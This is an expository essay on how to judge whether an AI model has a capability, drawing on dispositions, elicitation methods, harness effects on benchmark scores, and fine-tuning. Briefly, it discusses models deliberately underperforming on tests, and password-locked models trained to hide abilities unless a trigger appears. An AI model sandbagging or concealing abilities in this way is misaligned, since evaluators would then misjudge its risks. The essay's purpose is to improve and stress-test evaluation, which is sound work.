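A fink is a condition that removes a disposition just as it is about to show. David Lewis responded in 1997 that a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property that, if the glass kept it for long enough, would combine with a blow to make the glass break. On this analysis, the glass is fragile even if a sorcerer would turn it to steel just before anything hit it, because it would break when struck if it kept its present structure.

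Masks are harder for Lewis's analysis because the object keeps the relevant property but the disposition still doesn't show. Packaging inside a glass can stop it from breaking without changing the glass. In Alexander Bird's 1998 example, a poison doesn't kill because the victim takes an antidote, though the poison is as deadly as before. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees that Lewis's analysis handles finks but not masks, and proposes a reformulation to handle both.

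Both conditions have counterparts in AI systems. A filter that deletes a model's answers about explosives masks any ability the model has to give them. If a company's service instead switches to a weaker model when it detects such a question, the service loses the ability just when someone asks, as with a fink. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test may also be masking an ability.

The reversed fink is a problem for anyone looking for latent capabilities. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on worked factorizations to find out whether it can factor. If the model then succeeds, its success may be no better evidence that it could factor before the training than the current is evidence that the dead wire was already live.

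Several philosophers now define an ability to do X as a disposition to do X when one tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this view inherits some of the conditional analysis's problems. Randolph Clarke further objects that if something outside a person's control would stop her whenever she tried to do something, then it isn't up to her whether she does it, and in an ordinary sense she can't. She would still have the general ability, however. Evaluators often want to know about a model's general ability, because a filter that masks it may later be removed.

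### What stands in for trying

A language model has no evident intentions, so it is unclear what would count as its trying to do something. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability to do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They keep the conditional analysis but replace trying with something an evaluator can test.

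They identify the model with its weights and architecture. Everything else is a background condition, including the prompt's wording, the method for choosing tokens, and any filter on the answers. The evaluator also has to define what counts as doing X by choosing a range of questions and a standard of success. To test factoring, she might use four-digit numbers and require the correct largest prime factor.

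She might then credit the model with the capability if it reliably meets the standard under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that people who work on machine learning generally assume something like this, but this test would count coincidental successes. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 57 to any question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model would give the right answer without adding the numbers.

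BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. But Tom McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that much of its success came from shortcuts, such as answering yes when the statements shared enough words. It did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

Harding and Sharadin's full definition excludes these cases:

A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds in doing X across the chosen questions when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

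For a model, being directed at X takes the place of trying to do X. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing for it by checking that the output changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, and stays the same when she changes something that doesn't. For example, she could replace 4,641 with 4,655, whose largest prime factor is 19, and then go back to 4,641 but ask for the "biggest" prime factor. A model that is factoring should answer 19 to the first question and 17 to the second. The model instructed to answer 57 fails this test because it gives the same answer when the number changes.

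A model can pass the test and still give wrong answers. If Model A wrongly answers 23 to every wording of the question about 4,641 and 31 to every wording of the question about 4,655, its answers still depend on the right feature of the question. On this account, it is trying to factor and failing, at least under a plain prompt. When it has room to work in steps, it tries and reliably succeeds, so it has the capability.

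Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure. The evaluator puts many questions to the model under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that do not pass the test for trying, and checks how many of the rest are correct. The model counts as able if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. They don't specify a percentage, because the required reliability depends on the capability. For a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, even one situation in which the model does it may be a concern. But some threshold is necessary, because a program that picked every token at random would occasionally produce any given correct answer. The evaluator should also be cautious if she discards most of the outputs, because a model that attempts only 5 of 500 questions provides very little evidence of ability, even if it gets all 5 right.

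Because one good set of conditions is enough, a prompt might do the model's work for it, as the roll of paper does for Tom. Suppose every prompt includes the number's full factorization. Harding and Sharadin reply that a model that just repeats information from the prompt is not trying to do X, so those conditions don't count. But the evaluator has to choose her changes to the prompt carefully to find out whether the model is just repeating information. If she replaces 4,641 with 4,655 and updates the factors to match, the model's answer will change from 17 to 19 as it should, even if the model only picks the largest number in a list. She needs a mismatched prompt, such as one with the false factorization 4,655 = 3 × 7 × 13 × 17. A model that only reads the list will answer 17, but a model that can factor might also answer 17 because it defers to the user, so she would need more than one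 such prompt.

Harding and Sharadin accept that their test can't distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs in all circumstances. They also accept that the second half of the test is hard to apply to some tasks, such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters to the answer. They think evaluators may sometimes have to examine the computation inside the model.

### What this changes about evaluation

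On this account, a new condition can improve a model's results in two ways. Worked examples in a prompt may get the model to try the task, while room for written steps may make it more likely to succeed when it tries. According to Harding and Sharadin, reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly reduces the model's tendency to try. It makes a model much less likely to try to produce hate speech, but the model would usually still succeed if it tried, and suitable prompts can bring the behavior back.

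If such training worked perfectly, no prompt could ever get the model to try. Harding and Sharadin concede that we would then want to say the ability was gone, although the conditional might still be true, as in Lehrer's candy case. They could require that some action that would lead to X be *practically available* to the model, and they suggest measuring availability by how probable the relevant outputs are.

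The account also explains why a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a score, cannot define a capability. A model may have memorized the answers, and the questions may differ from those it will get in use. Comparing two models under identical prompts can also be unfair, because the same wording may hinder one more than the other. Harding and Sharadin would compare each model under the conditions in which it does best. Percy Liang and colleagues, who built the HELM evaluation suite, avoided tailoring prompts to particular models because they regarded prompts as part of users' behavior. Their approach makes sense for measuring what an ordinary user will get from a model, which is different from measuring what the model can do.

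### Success only after fine-tuning

Model C names 17 only after fine-tuning on twenty questions about French history. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights, so they count the fine-tuned Model C as a new model. Its ability to factor therefore does not show that the old model could factor. They add that if a little training is enough, that is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability, and that the amount of computation needed might measure how hard the ability was to bring out.

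By this measure, Model C's twenty examples are better evidence than the thousands of worked factorizations that Model D needs. But a small amount of training can also teach something new. A person can learn the rule for divisibility by 3 from one sentence, and a model might learn an equally simple rule from twenty examples. So the content of the examples matters too, and Model C's contain nothing that could have taught it to factor.

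Lewis's analysis of finks suggests a different reading, on which fine-tuning need not destroy what we are asking about. We could ask whether the old weights had some property that made factoring possible, and whether that property survived the training. If the twenty examples changed only how the model formats an answer, without changing the part that factors, then removing the obstacle was like unpacking the glass. In Model D, the training probably built that part. Behavior after training does not by itself distinguish these cases, so experiments on whether further training reveals a capability or creates it need other evidence.

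Before its training, Model D could at least *become* able to factor. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) approaches the difference between having an ability and being able to acquire one from the other direction, by comparing two systems that already share an ability. The paper, a September 2026 preprint, argues from constructed examples and short proofs rather than experiments on language models. Wu imagines two systems that hold the same map of six locations and search it with the same procedure. Both can find the shortest route between any two locations, including routes nobody has asked about before. Both then receive reports covering all 15 possible connections in a new network. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old one. Even exhaustive testing on the old map would not have revealed this difference.

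The reverse is also possible, since a skilled mapmaker who has just arrived in a strange valley has no map of it. Model D was in that position with factoring. Wu also points out that we must say which system has the capacity to learn. The weights can learn to factor only when combined with a training program and a supply of examples, so a company that releases only the weights has released something with different abilities from the combined system.

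Whether a system is able to learn a rule can also depend on how the rule is presented. In another of Wu's examples, a system can adopt any of six rules for sorting devices if someone states the rule, but it can't work out which rule is correct from labeled devices. Likewise, when a language model follows a new rule stated in its prompt, this shows that it can learn the rule from a description, but not that it could find the rule from examples.

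### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction in 1965 between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. People lose track of long sentences when they are tired, but they still know their grammar. In 2020, Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between humans and machines should make the same distinction, because the same test can limit their performance in different ways.

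Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without referring to knowledge, in case only humans can have knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behavior meets some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. According to them, researchers often warn that a language model can succeed without competence, but seldom consider that a competent model can fail. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence, because it overlooks auxiliary factors, such as the panic that can make a capable pupil fail a test.

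An unequal comparison can make a model seem less capable than it is. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback on the task, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

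Millière and Rathkopf also count limits on computation as auxiliary factors. Having a model write out its steps relaxes such a limit, but any improvement could come from the words themselves rather than the extra computation. An experimental model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues separates these explanations because it can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. In one example, someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars had to buy larger jars because something was too big. With few repetitions, the model ranked "jars" above "glow sticks" as the missing word. With more, it ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher.

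A model can also perform poorly because one of its mechanisms interferes with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network developed a general method for adding, but answers it had memorized earlier interfered with its results on new sums until further training removed them. This may be the clearest case of poor performance hiding a competence, because the researchers could identify the method inside the network while its scores were still poor.

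### Tests that hide what small models can do

Developmental psychologists have long argued that young children fail some tests because of *task demands*, such as understanding the question or holding back a tempting response, and not because they lack the capacity under test. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. None had been fine-tuned. Each task came in a version with higher demands and one with lower demands:

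| Task | Higher demands | Lower demands | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Give the right option the highest probability | Yes |
| Solve a word problem with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one | Not significantly |
| Predict the last word of a passage | Respond to a question about which word comes next | Give the word a high probability after the passage itself | Yes |
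| Recognize the grammatical sentence in a pair | Say which sentence is better | Give the grammatical sentence a higher probability | Yes, narrowly |

In one of the word problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Larger models tended strongly to give the tempting answers, so greater size did not bring better reasoning on these problems.

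The models generally scored higher on the versions with lower demands, and Hu and Frank's main finding is that this advantage was greater for smaller models. The Pythia models were an exception. Their gap stayed about the same at every size, which Hu and Frank suggest may be because they were trained on much less text. They also found that the advantage was similarly related to training when they tracked one model, OLMo 7B, on two tasks. It showed signs of each ability earlier in training when the demands were low.

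The results for grammar and word prediction seem more convincing than those for digit patterns. A model that knows nothing will still do better at choosing from a list than at writing an answer, because it will sometimes guess right, and guessing will tend to widen that gap most for the weakest models. In the grammar task, both versions offer two options, so guessing would score 50 percent on either. Some models scored near that level when asked which sentence was better, but they gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability more often than they chose it. They had learned the grammatical pattern but could not use it to answer a question about grammar.

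These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and current ones can certainly say which of two sentences is better. But the format of a test can still matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a recent result by Kouwenhoven and colleagues on a false-belief test, a test of whether a model can keep track of what a character wrongly believes. A model without chatbot training may be unable to answer in the required format but still show this ability in the probabilities it gives to different endings.

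### Can every failure be excused?

If bad performance never counts against competence, then no result could show that a model lacks an ability, and saying it has one would mean very little. For example, someone could maintain that Tom is a fine pianist, however badly he plays, by always blaming his fingers.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that it would be inconsistent to demand near-perfect scores from a model, since linguists have traditionally ignored people's slips when describing human competence. But the paper allows that human errors should count as well if the gap between human competence and performance is narrower than many linguists assume.

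A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to decide whether an excuse for a model's failure is legitimate. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or surpass people on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", where the answer is MNQ. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested models with reordered alphabets. The models did worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models did badly, and reported that a model succeeded when it could run computer code. Lewis and Mitchell could answer that people also have to keep track of positions to solve the puzzle, so perhaps doing so is part of the reasoning.

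Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. Talking about grammar is independent of following grammatical patterns, so it meets the second requirement. Counting in an unfamiliar alphabet is less clearly independent of solving the analogy. Tom's finger movements fail the second requirement, since moving his fingers correctly is most of playing the piano.

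An explanation that blames a model's failure on something other than a missing ability should be testable. For example, if a model fails a task only because it has trouble counting, it should succeed when something else does the counting, and it should struggle with other tasks that involve counting. The same help should do much less for a control model that lacks the ability. If an explanation leads to no such predictions, it gives no reason to think the model has the ability.

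We can avoid some of the argument about Model A by specifying the ability more exactly. Many people can multiply two three-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads, and we don't need to decide which of these is "really" multiplying. The same goes for Model A's factoring with and without written steps. It is reasonable to call the limit on steps auxiliary when asking whether the model can factor at all, but a mistake when asking whether it can factor within a single forward pass.

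On Harding and Sharadin's account, it is still easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. Reliable success under one set of background conditions is enough to establish a capability, but showing that a model lacks it would require ruling out every set, and no evaluator can try every prompt. The strength of a negative result therefore depends on how thoroughly the evaluator has searched, and failure under a single plain prompt is weak evidence.

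## Prompts, repeated samples and tools as ways to draw out a capability

An evaluator who suspects that a plain prompt has missed a capability can try other prompts, repeated samples or tools before changing the model's weights. But each method gives the model something extra, and a success is evidence about the model only if the evaluator did not supply the ability herself.

| Method | What the evaluator supplies | What must come from the model |
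|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A clearer or more suitable request | The method and the answer |
| Worked examples | A format, and perhaps a method | The application to a new question |
| Written steps | Room for more forward passes | Every step |
| Repeated sampling | Many attempts, and often a way to recognize the right one | Correct answers more often than guessing would produce them |
| Tools or a surrounding program | Calculation or memory, and sometimes strategy | Whatever decisions remain |

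### "Let's think step by step"

The best-known result of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems. When prompted to answer directly, the model solved 17.7 percent of the MultiArith problems and 10.4 percent of a harder set, GSM8K. The researchers then started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and added a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a number out of what it had written. The scores rose to 78.7 and 40.7 percent.

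These words contain no arithmetic and are the same for every problem, so they can't indicate which number is right. Kojima and colleagues also tried 15 other wordings on MultiArith. Starting the reply with "First," gave 77.3 percent accuracy, and "Let's think" gave 57.5. "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5 and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8, both about what the model scored with no added words. So added text helped only when it encouraged the model to write out its reasoning.

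The phrase did not improve answers to common-sense questions or very easy arithmetic, and it helped smaller models little. *QuantumBench* (2025) reports a similar pattern for ten newer models on quantum science problems, where models that started with too little ability could not improve much. Weak models can serve as a rough control, because the phrase should have helped them too if it supplied the missing ability.

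Like Model A, GPT-3 produced every step itself. This is good evidence that it could do the arithmetic when it could write out the steps, but not that it already held the answers.

### Worked examples

Kojima and colleagues also put eight solved problems in the prompt. Examples that gave only the answers raised the MultiArith score to 33.8 percent, while examples with written steps raised it to 93.0, well above the score with the phrase alone. But when the examples were common-sense questions with written steps, the score was only 27.0. Relevant examples must have done more than get the model to write at length. They might have taught it a method or shown it what a good answer looks like.

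Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that examples in the prompt appeared to help stronger models mostly because the models copied a format that scoring programs could read. Some widely used programs took the last number in a model's output as its answer to a GSM8K problem. Models that saw no examples often put their answer in a marked box instead, and the programs counted some of these correct answers as wrong. Once the researchers fixed the scoring, the models generally did as well or better without examples. The researchers also replaced half of the text in the examples with "XXX". This made little difference in most settings, so the content of the examples probably contributed little to the scores.

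Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, did improve when they saw examples, even with the corrected scoring. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the examples supplied intermediate steps that these models had trouble producing themselves. The same eight examples may therefore teach part of the method to a weaker model but do little more than set a format for a stronger one.

Worked examples can also hide what a model can do. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three mid-sized models on GSM8K, with these percentages correct:

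| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The phrase that quadrupled GPT-3's score on MultiArith adds only about two points for the first two models. Their training included many step-by-step solutions, so they already write out steps when given only the problem, and the problem alone is no longer a plain prompt for them. Llama is less consistent. On a problem about mixing fruit drinks, it began with a wrong answer of 16 liters, reached the correct figure of 15 along the way, then continued reasoning and ended with a wrong answer.

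Pushkin and colleagues think human-written examples distract the stronger models by making them adapt to someone else's style and format. How an evaluator reads the answers matters even more. With a single human-written example, Qwen scored 3.0 percent when a program searched for the answer in the format of the original data, and 86.9 percent when it was prompted again for just the final number. An evaluator who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model could hardly do school arithmetic.

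These three models are small by 2026 standards. Larger "reasoning" models often set their own amount of working, so identical prompts may not create identical conditions. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT-5 the same counting question in two conversations. The model worked for less than five seconds in the first and reported 77 references, then worked for about 400 seconds in the second and got the count right. One pair of conversations doesn't prove much, but it is a reason to control how long a model may work when comparing its answers.

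### A capability that ordinary prompts could not reach

In all these cases, some ordinary text was enough to bring out the capability. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied models that, for part of their training, had a capability that ordinary prompts could not bring out.

They trained small image generators on pictures of colored shapes. In the main experiment, the models saw large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but never small blue ones. The test was whether a model could put the two familiar properties together and draw a small blue circle. The researchers saved copies of each model during training and tried three methods on them:

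- **Ordinary prompting** gave the model the values for "small" and "blue" in the same form as in training.
- **Overprompting** asked for a more extreme blue than the usual one.
- **Latent intervention** added or subtracted the component for a property, such as blue, in the model's internal representation while it was running.

With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while others never did. The other two methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. Someone who tested one of these models with ordinary prompts at step 7,000 would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't draw small blue circles.

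The extra blue the researchers supplied was not enough on its own to produce small blue circles, since neither of the stronger methods produced them before about 6,000 training steps. The early copies of the model are good controls because they have the same architecture and training data and received the same treatment. The model also had to be able to apply the push toward blue to a small circle without changing anything else.

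Park and colleagues believe that the later training mainly connected the prompt to an ability that had already formed. As evidence, they took the part of a finished model that processes the prompt and put it into copies of the model from earlier in training. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point as the other two methods did.

They also trained a model on photographs of celebrities that included no women wearing hats. Over two million training steps, ordinary prompts never reliably produced such pictures, but latent interventions did. The researchers suggest that generative models generally have hidden capabilities of this kind. However, their evidence comes mostly from toy images, and a language model's abilities are rarely as easy to separate as color and size. The experiments do establish that a capability can exist even when every ordinary prompt fails to draw it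 out, a possibility evaluators might otherwise have dismissed as purely theoretical.

### Many samples, and the problem of luck

Repeated sampling seems to avoid the question of who supplied what, because the prompt stays the same and every answer comes from the model. People who test models on programming tasks usually report the result as pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* samples is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it from *n* samples of which *c* are correct:

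pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that include no correct sample. The fraction is therefore the share of possible draws that fail completely. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, an evaluator can calculate pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 from one batch of samples.

Model B named 17 as the largest prime factor of 4,641 in 3 of 1,000 samples. Its pass@1 is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent, and its pass@100 is

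1 − (900 × 899 × 898) / (1,000 × 999 × 998) ≈ 27 percent.

The 2021 paper shows that a simpler method, which treats the measured rate as the model's true rate, consistently gives estimates that are too low. Here, that method would use 0.3 percent and calculate 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26 percent.

A success rate of 27 percent sounds like a modest but real ability. But suppose a program knows nothing about factoring and picks uniformly from 500 possible answers, one of which is right. Its chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries is

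1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 percent.

Guessing would give a pass@100 of about 18 percent, not far below Model B's, and would produce three or more correct answers in 1,000 tries about a third of the time. So Model B's three successes are quite compatible with guessing.

The number 500 is only an illustration, and a realistic number is hard to choose. A model that guessed evenly among the more than 600 primes below 4,641 would rarely name 17, but a model that had no idea might well favor small primes. If it chose evenly among the 25 primes below 100, it would name 17 about 40 times in 1,000, and Model B would be doing much worse than guessing. The baseline therefore has to reflect how the model actually guesses, which the evaluator can estimate by asking about numbers for which 17 is the wrong answer. If Model B also names 17 about three times in 1,000 when she asks about 4,655, its successes on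 4,641 are no sign that it can factor.

Lucky guesses are much less of a problem when the answer is long. Almost no random string of characters is a working computer program, so if 3 of 1,000 samples solve a hard programming problem, the model must have contributed a great deal. This is one reason pass@k makes more sense for code than for multiple-choice questions.

Even then, someone has to find the three good samples. In programming, automatic tests can do this, so a person who has the tests can make practical use of a model that succeeds 0.3 percent of the time. In other subjects, the evaluator may pick out the right answer because she already knows it. Picking one sample out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, and naming one answer out of 500 takes about 9, so by choosing the sample she may supply as much information as the answer contains.

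Taking the most common answer avoids this, since nobody needs to know which one is right. Kojima and colleagues report that PaLM, a large model from Google, solved 43.0 percent of GSM8K problems with "Let's think step by step", and 70.1 percent when it took a vote among many samples. This is better evidence of ability than a high pass@k, because the model's own outputs favored the right answer. A vote would not help Model B unless its wrong answers were so scattered that three votes were enough to win. (Researchers also rely on pass@k in a dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a model, where the guessing baseline matters again.)

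### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Many current tests give a model a long task and a *harness*, a program that passes the model information, carries out the actions it chooses and controls what it can see of its earlier work. The harness can change the model's score as much as any prompt can.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how well a system copes with something new. The player sees a grid of colored cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), depends on how efficiently the player completes each level. If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and the model needs 100, the ratio is 0.1, and the model's score for that level is the square of this, or 1 percent. A score of 60 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model won 60 percent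 of the games.

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on games that are not public. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other.

The first, the Standard harness, is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. The model can write notes that remain available on later turns, but it has to select what goes in them, and its hidden reasoning does not carry over. The second, the Provider Adapter harness, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so they fit into the model's input.

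OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows more clearly why this matters so much, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the foundation's harness at the time, the model had to work out the game afresh at every move. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, and the oldest parts of the record were dropped once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but the foundation's own tests of Astra suggest the same.

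In the same tests, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 percent in the Standard harness at maximum effort. With effort set to "none", there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain presumably came from better handling of the conversation's history.

Neither score describes the weights alone. The 62.7 percent is for the weights with a minimal interface and whatever notes the model kept. The 99.9 percent is for the weights with OpenAI's memory features, which is much closer to what OpenAI's customers use. ARC Prize now reports the two separately because they serve different purposes. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, or a new model with an old one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including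 TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9 percent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the older model had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

The higher score seems more informative about what Astra could do. The Provider Adapter gives the model better access to what it has already seen and worked out, but contains no information about the games, so the Standard harness was partly masking an ability the model had. The people who set the human baseline also remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next.

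Other harnesses supply much more. The foundation has released one that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying the moves of human players, so its score would be the same with any model or with none. A less extreme harness, from Duke University, was designed using a few of the public games, and the foundation then tested it on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent without the harness and 97.1 percent with it. In another game, it scored 0.0 percent either way. The first result shows that Opus could make sense of the grid and choose valid moves once it had a suitable strategy, but much of that strategy came from people. To find out how much of the strategy came from people, an evaluator can test the harness on games its designers have not seen, as the foundation did, or run it with a weaker model.

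Tools that run code raise the same issue. In another test, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is fair, but the interpreter only ran the programs. Similarly, writing a short program to factor 4,641 shows that a model has a method, even though a computer does the dividing. Looking the number up in an online table of factors shows much less.

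The boundary between a model and its harness also moves over time. Written reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. Some of what evaluators supplied in 2022 therefore counts as part of the model in 2026.

### How hard evaluators look

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities worry most about underestimating a model, because someone else may later find the prompt or harness they missed. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that research has found gains from elicitation comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computation in training. A careless test could therefore make a model look much less capable than it is.

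The institute's researchers work from a checklist. They establish a baseline, run a pilot study, look for and fix glaring failures, and aim to try every prompting technique that might help. They also try to keep test material from leaking into the prompts or harnesses they develop, and they record failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute adds that a novice with a chat window is less likely to get a capability out of a model than an expert team with plenty of computing power, so evaluators may want to match their effort to that of the people they are worried about.

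METR, a research organization that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, similarly advises evaluators in its elicitation guidance to go through a model's failures and separate the real ones from "spurious" ones, such as refusals or formatting errors, that a modest fix would probably remove. In the system card for o1, the report published with the model in December 2024, OpenAI described the test results as a lower bound on what the model could do, because other prompts, longer runs, further training or a different harness might bring out more.

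A failed attempt leaves only a lower bound on a capability because it is evidence about the conditions the evaluator tried. Suppose she takes 1,000 samples with one prompt and none is correct. A model with a true success rate of 0.3 percent would fail all 1,000 times only about 5 percent of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So she can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3 percent *with that prompt*. More samples would lower this limit further, but she would learn very little about the rate with another prompt. Repeating the ARC-AGI-3 test of GPT-5.6 Sol with the original harness would only have increased confidence in the low score.

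A high score is a lower bound only on the capability of the whole system that achieved it. If the harness contained a strategy, or the model was guessing, the score may overstate what the model itself can do. Evaluators therefore need to check successes as well as failures, but the usual emphasis on trying harder to draw out a capability can make them forget to check the successes.

If better prompts and harnesses stop improving a model's score, that is some evidence that the model is near its limit, but the next change of settings may still triple the score. An evaluator who could only send text would also have missed what Park's image generator could do with women and hats, however many prompts she tried. To find it, she would have needed access to the model's activations or permission to retrain the model, and outside evaluators often have neither.

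## Whether further training reveals a capability or creates it

Suppose an evaluator is allowed to retrain a model and fine-tunes it on 50 worked factorizations. Afterwards, the model can factor four-digit numbers that were not among them. As with Models C and D, its answers alone don't show whether the training removed an obstacle or taught it to factor.

A control model can help here, as it can with prompts. The evaluator trains a second model on the same 50 examples, choosing one that can't factor but is otherwise as similar as possible to the first. If the control model learns to factor too, the examples are enough to teach the skill, and the first model's success isn't evidence that it already had the skill. If the control model still fails, the first model probably started with some advantage.

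### Counting the examples a model saves

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this kind of advantage in himself in the 1880s. He memorized lists of meaningless syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and learned them again. Relearning took him less work than learning had, so he must have retained something he couldn't recall. We can define a similar *savings score* for models:

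savings = 1 − (examples the model needs / examples the control model needs)

If the model needs 50 examples to reach a given accuracy and the control model needs 5,000 to reach the same accuracy, the score is 1 − 50/5,000 = 0.99. A score of 0 means the model had no advantage. The score is negative if the model needs more examples than the control model, for instance because it was trained to resist fine-tuning.

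Ebbinghaus knew that he had once learned the lists, whereas an evaluator wants to infer from the savings what her model has learned. But savings can also be high because the learner already knows something related. An Italian speaker will learn Spanish vocabulary much faster than a Japanese speaker, even if neither has studied Spanish. Likewise, a model that can already divide and recognize small primes might need only 50 examples to learn to combine these skills, while a control model that can't divide needs 5,000. The first model's savings score would be 0.99, even though it couldn't factor before the training. In Aristotle's terms, it would have been like someone who could learn to read quickly but hadn't yet done so.

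The score also depends on the control model. The same model would score 0.5 against a control that could divide and needed only 100 examples. Almost any language model would score nearly 1 on almost any task against a network with random weights, which would first have to learn to read the question. The ideal control model would have every skill that makes factoring easier to learn but lack factoring itself. Such a model is hard to build because factoring consists largely of those skills.

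A savings score also doesn't reflect what the examples contain. One of Model C's questions about French history counts the same as a worked factorization, though only the factorization could teach a model to factor.

### Capabilities hidden on purpose

The results of fine-tuning would be easier to interpret if we knew what the model could do beforehand. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ensured that they knew by hiding the capabilities on purpose. They trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate the poor programs of a model with 1 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model without the password to see how much of its hidden ability they could recover.

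Typing the password shows what the locked model can already do, because it changes no weights and gives the model no information about how to do the task.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematical problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One program can't teach a model to program, so the training must have revealed an ability that was already there. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because such short answers give the model little to learn from.

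Training on one type of mathematical problem also restored performance on others, and training on one locked subject usually restored the others even when the researchers had locked each with a different password. But training on a subject they had never locked did little to restore the locked ones. So if Model C had still been unable to factor after training on French history, that would have been weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

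The method was less reliable without good demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from tests like Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

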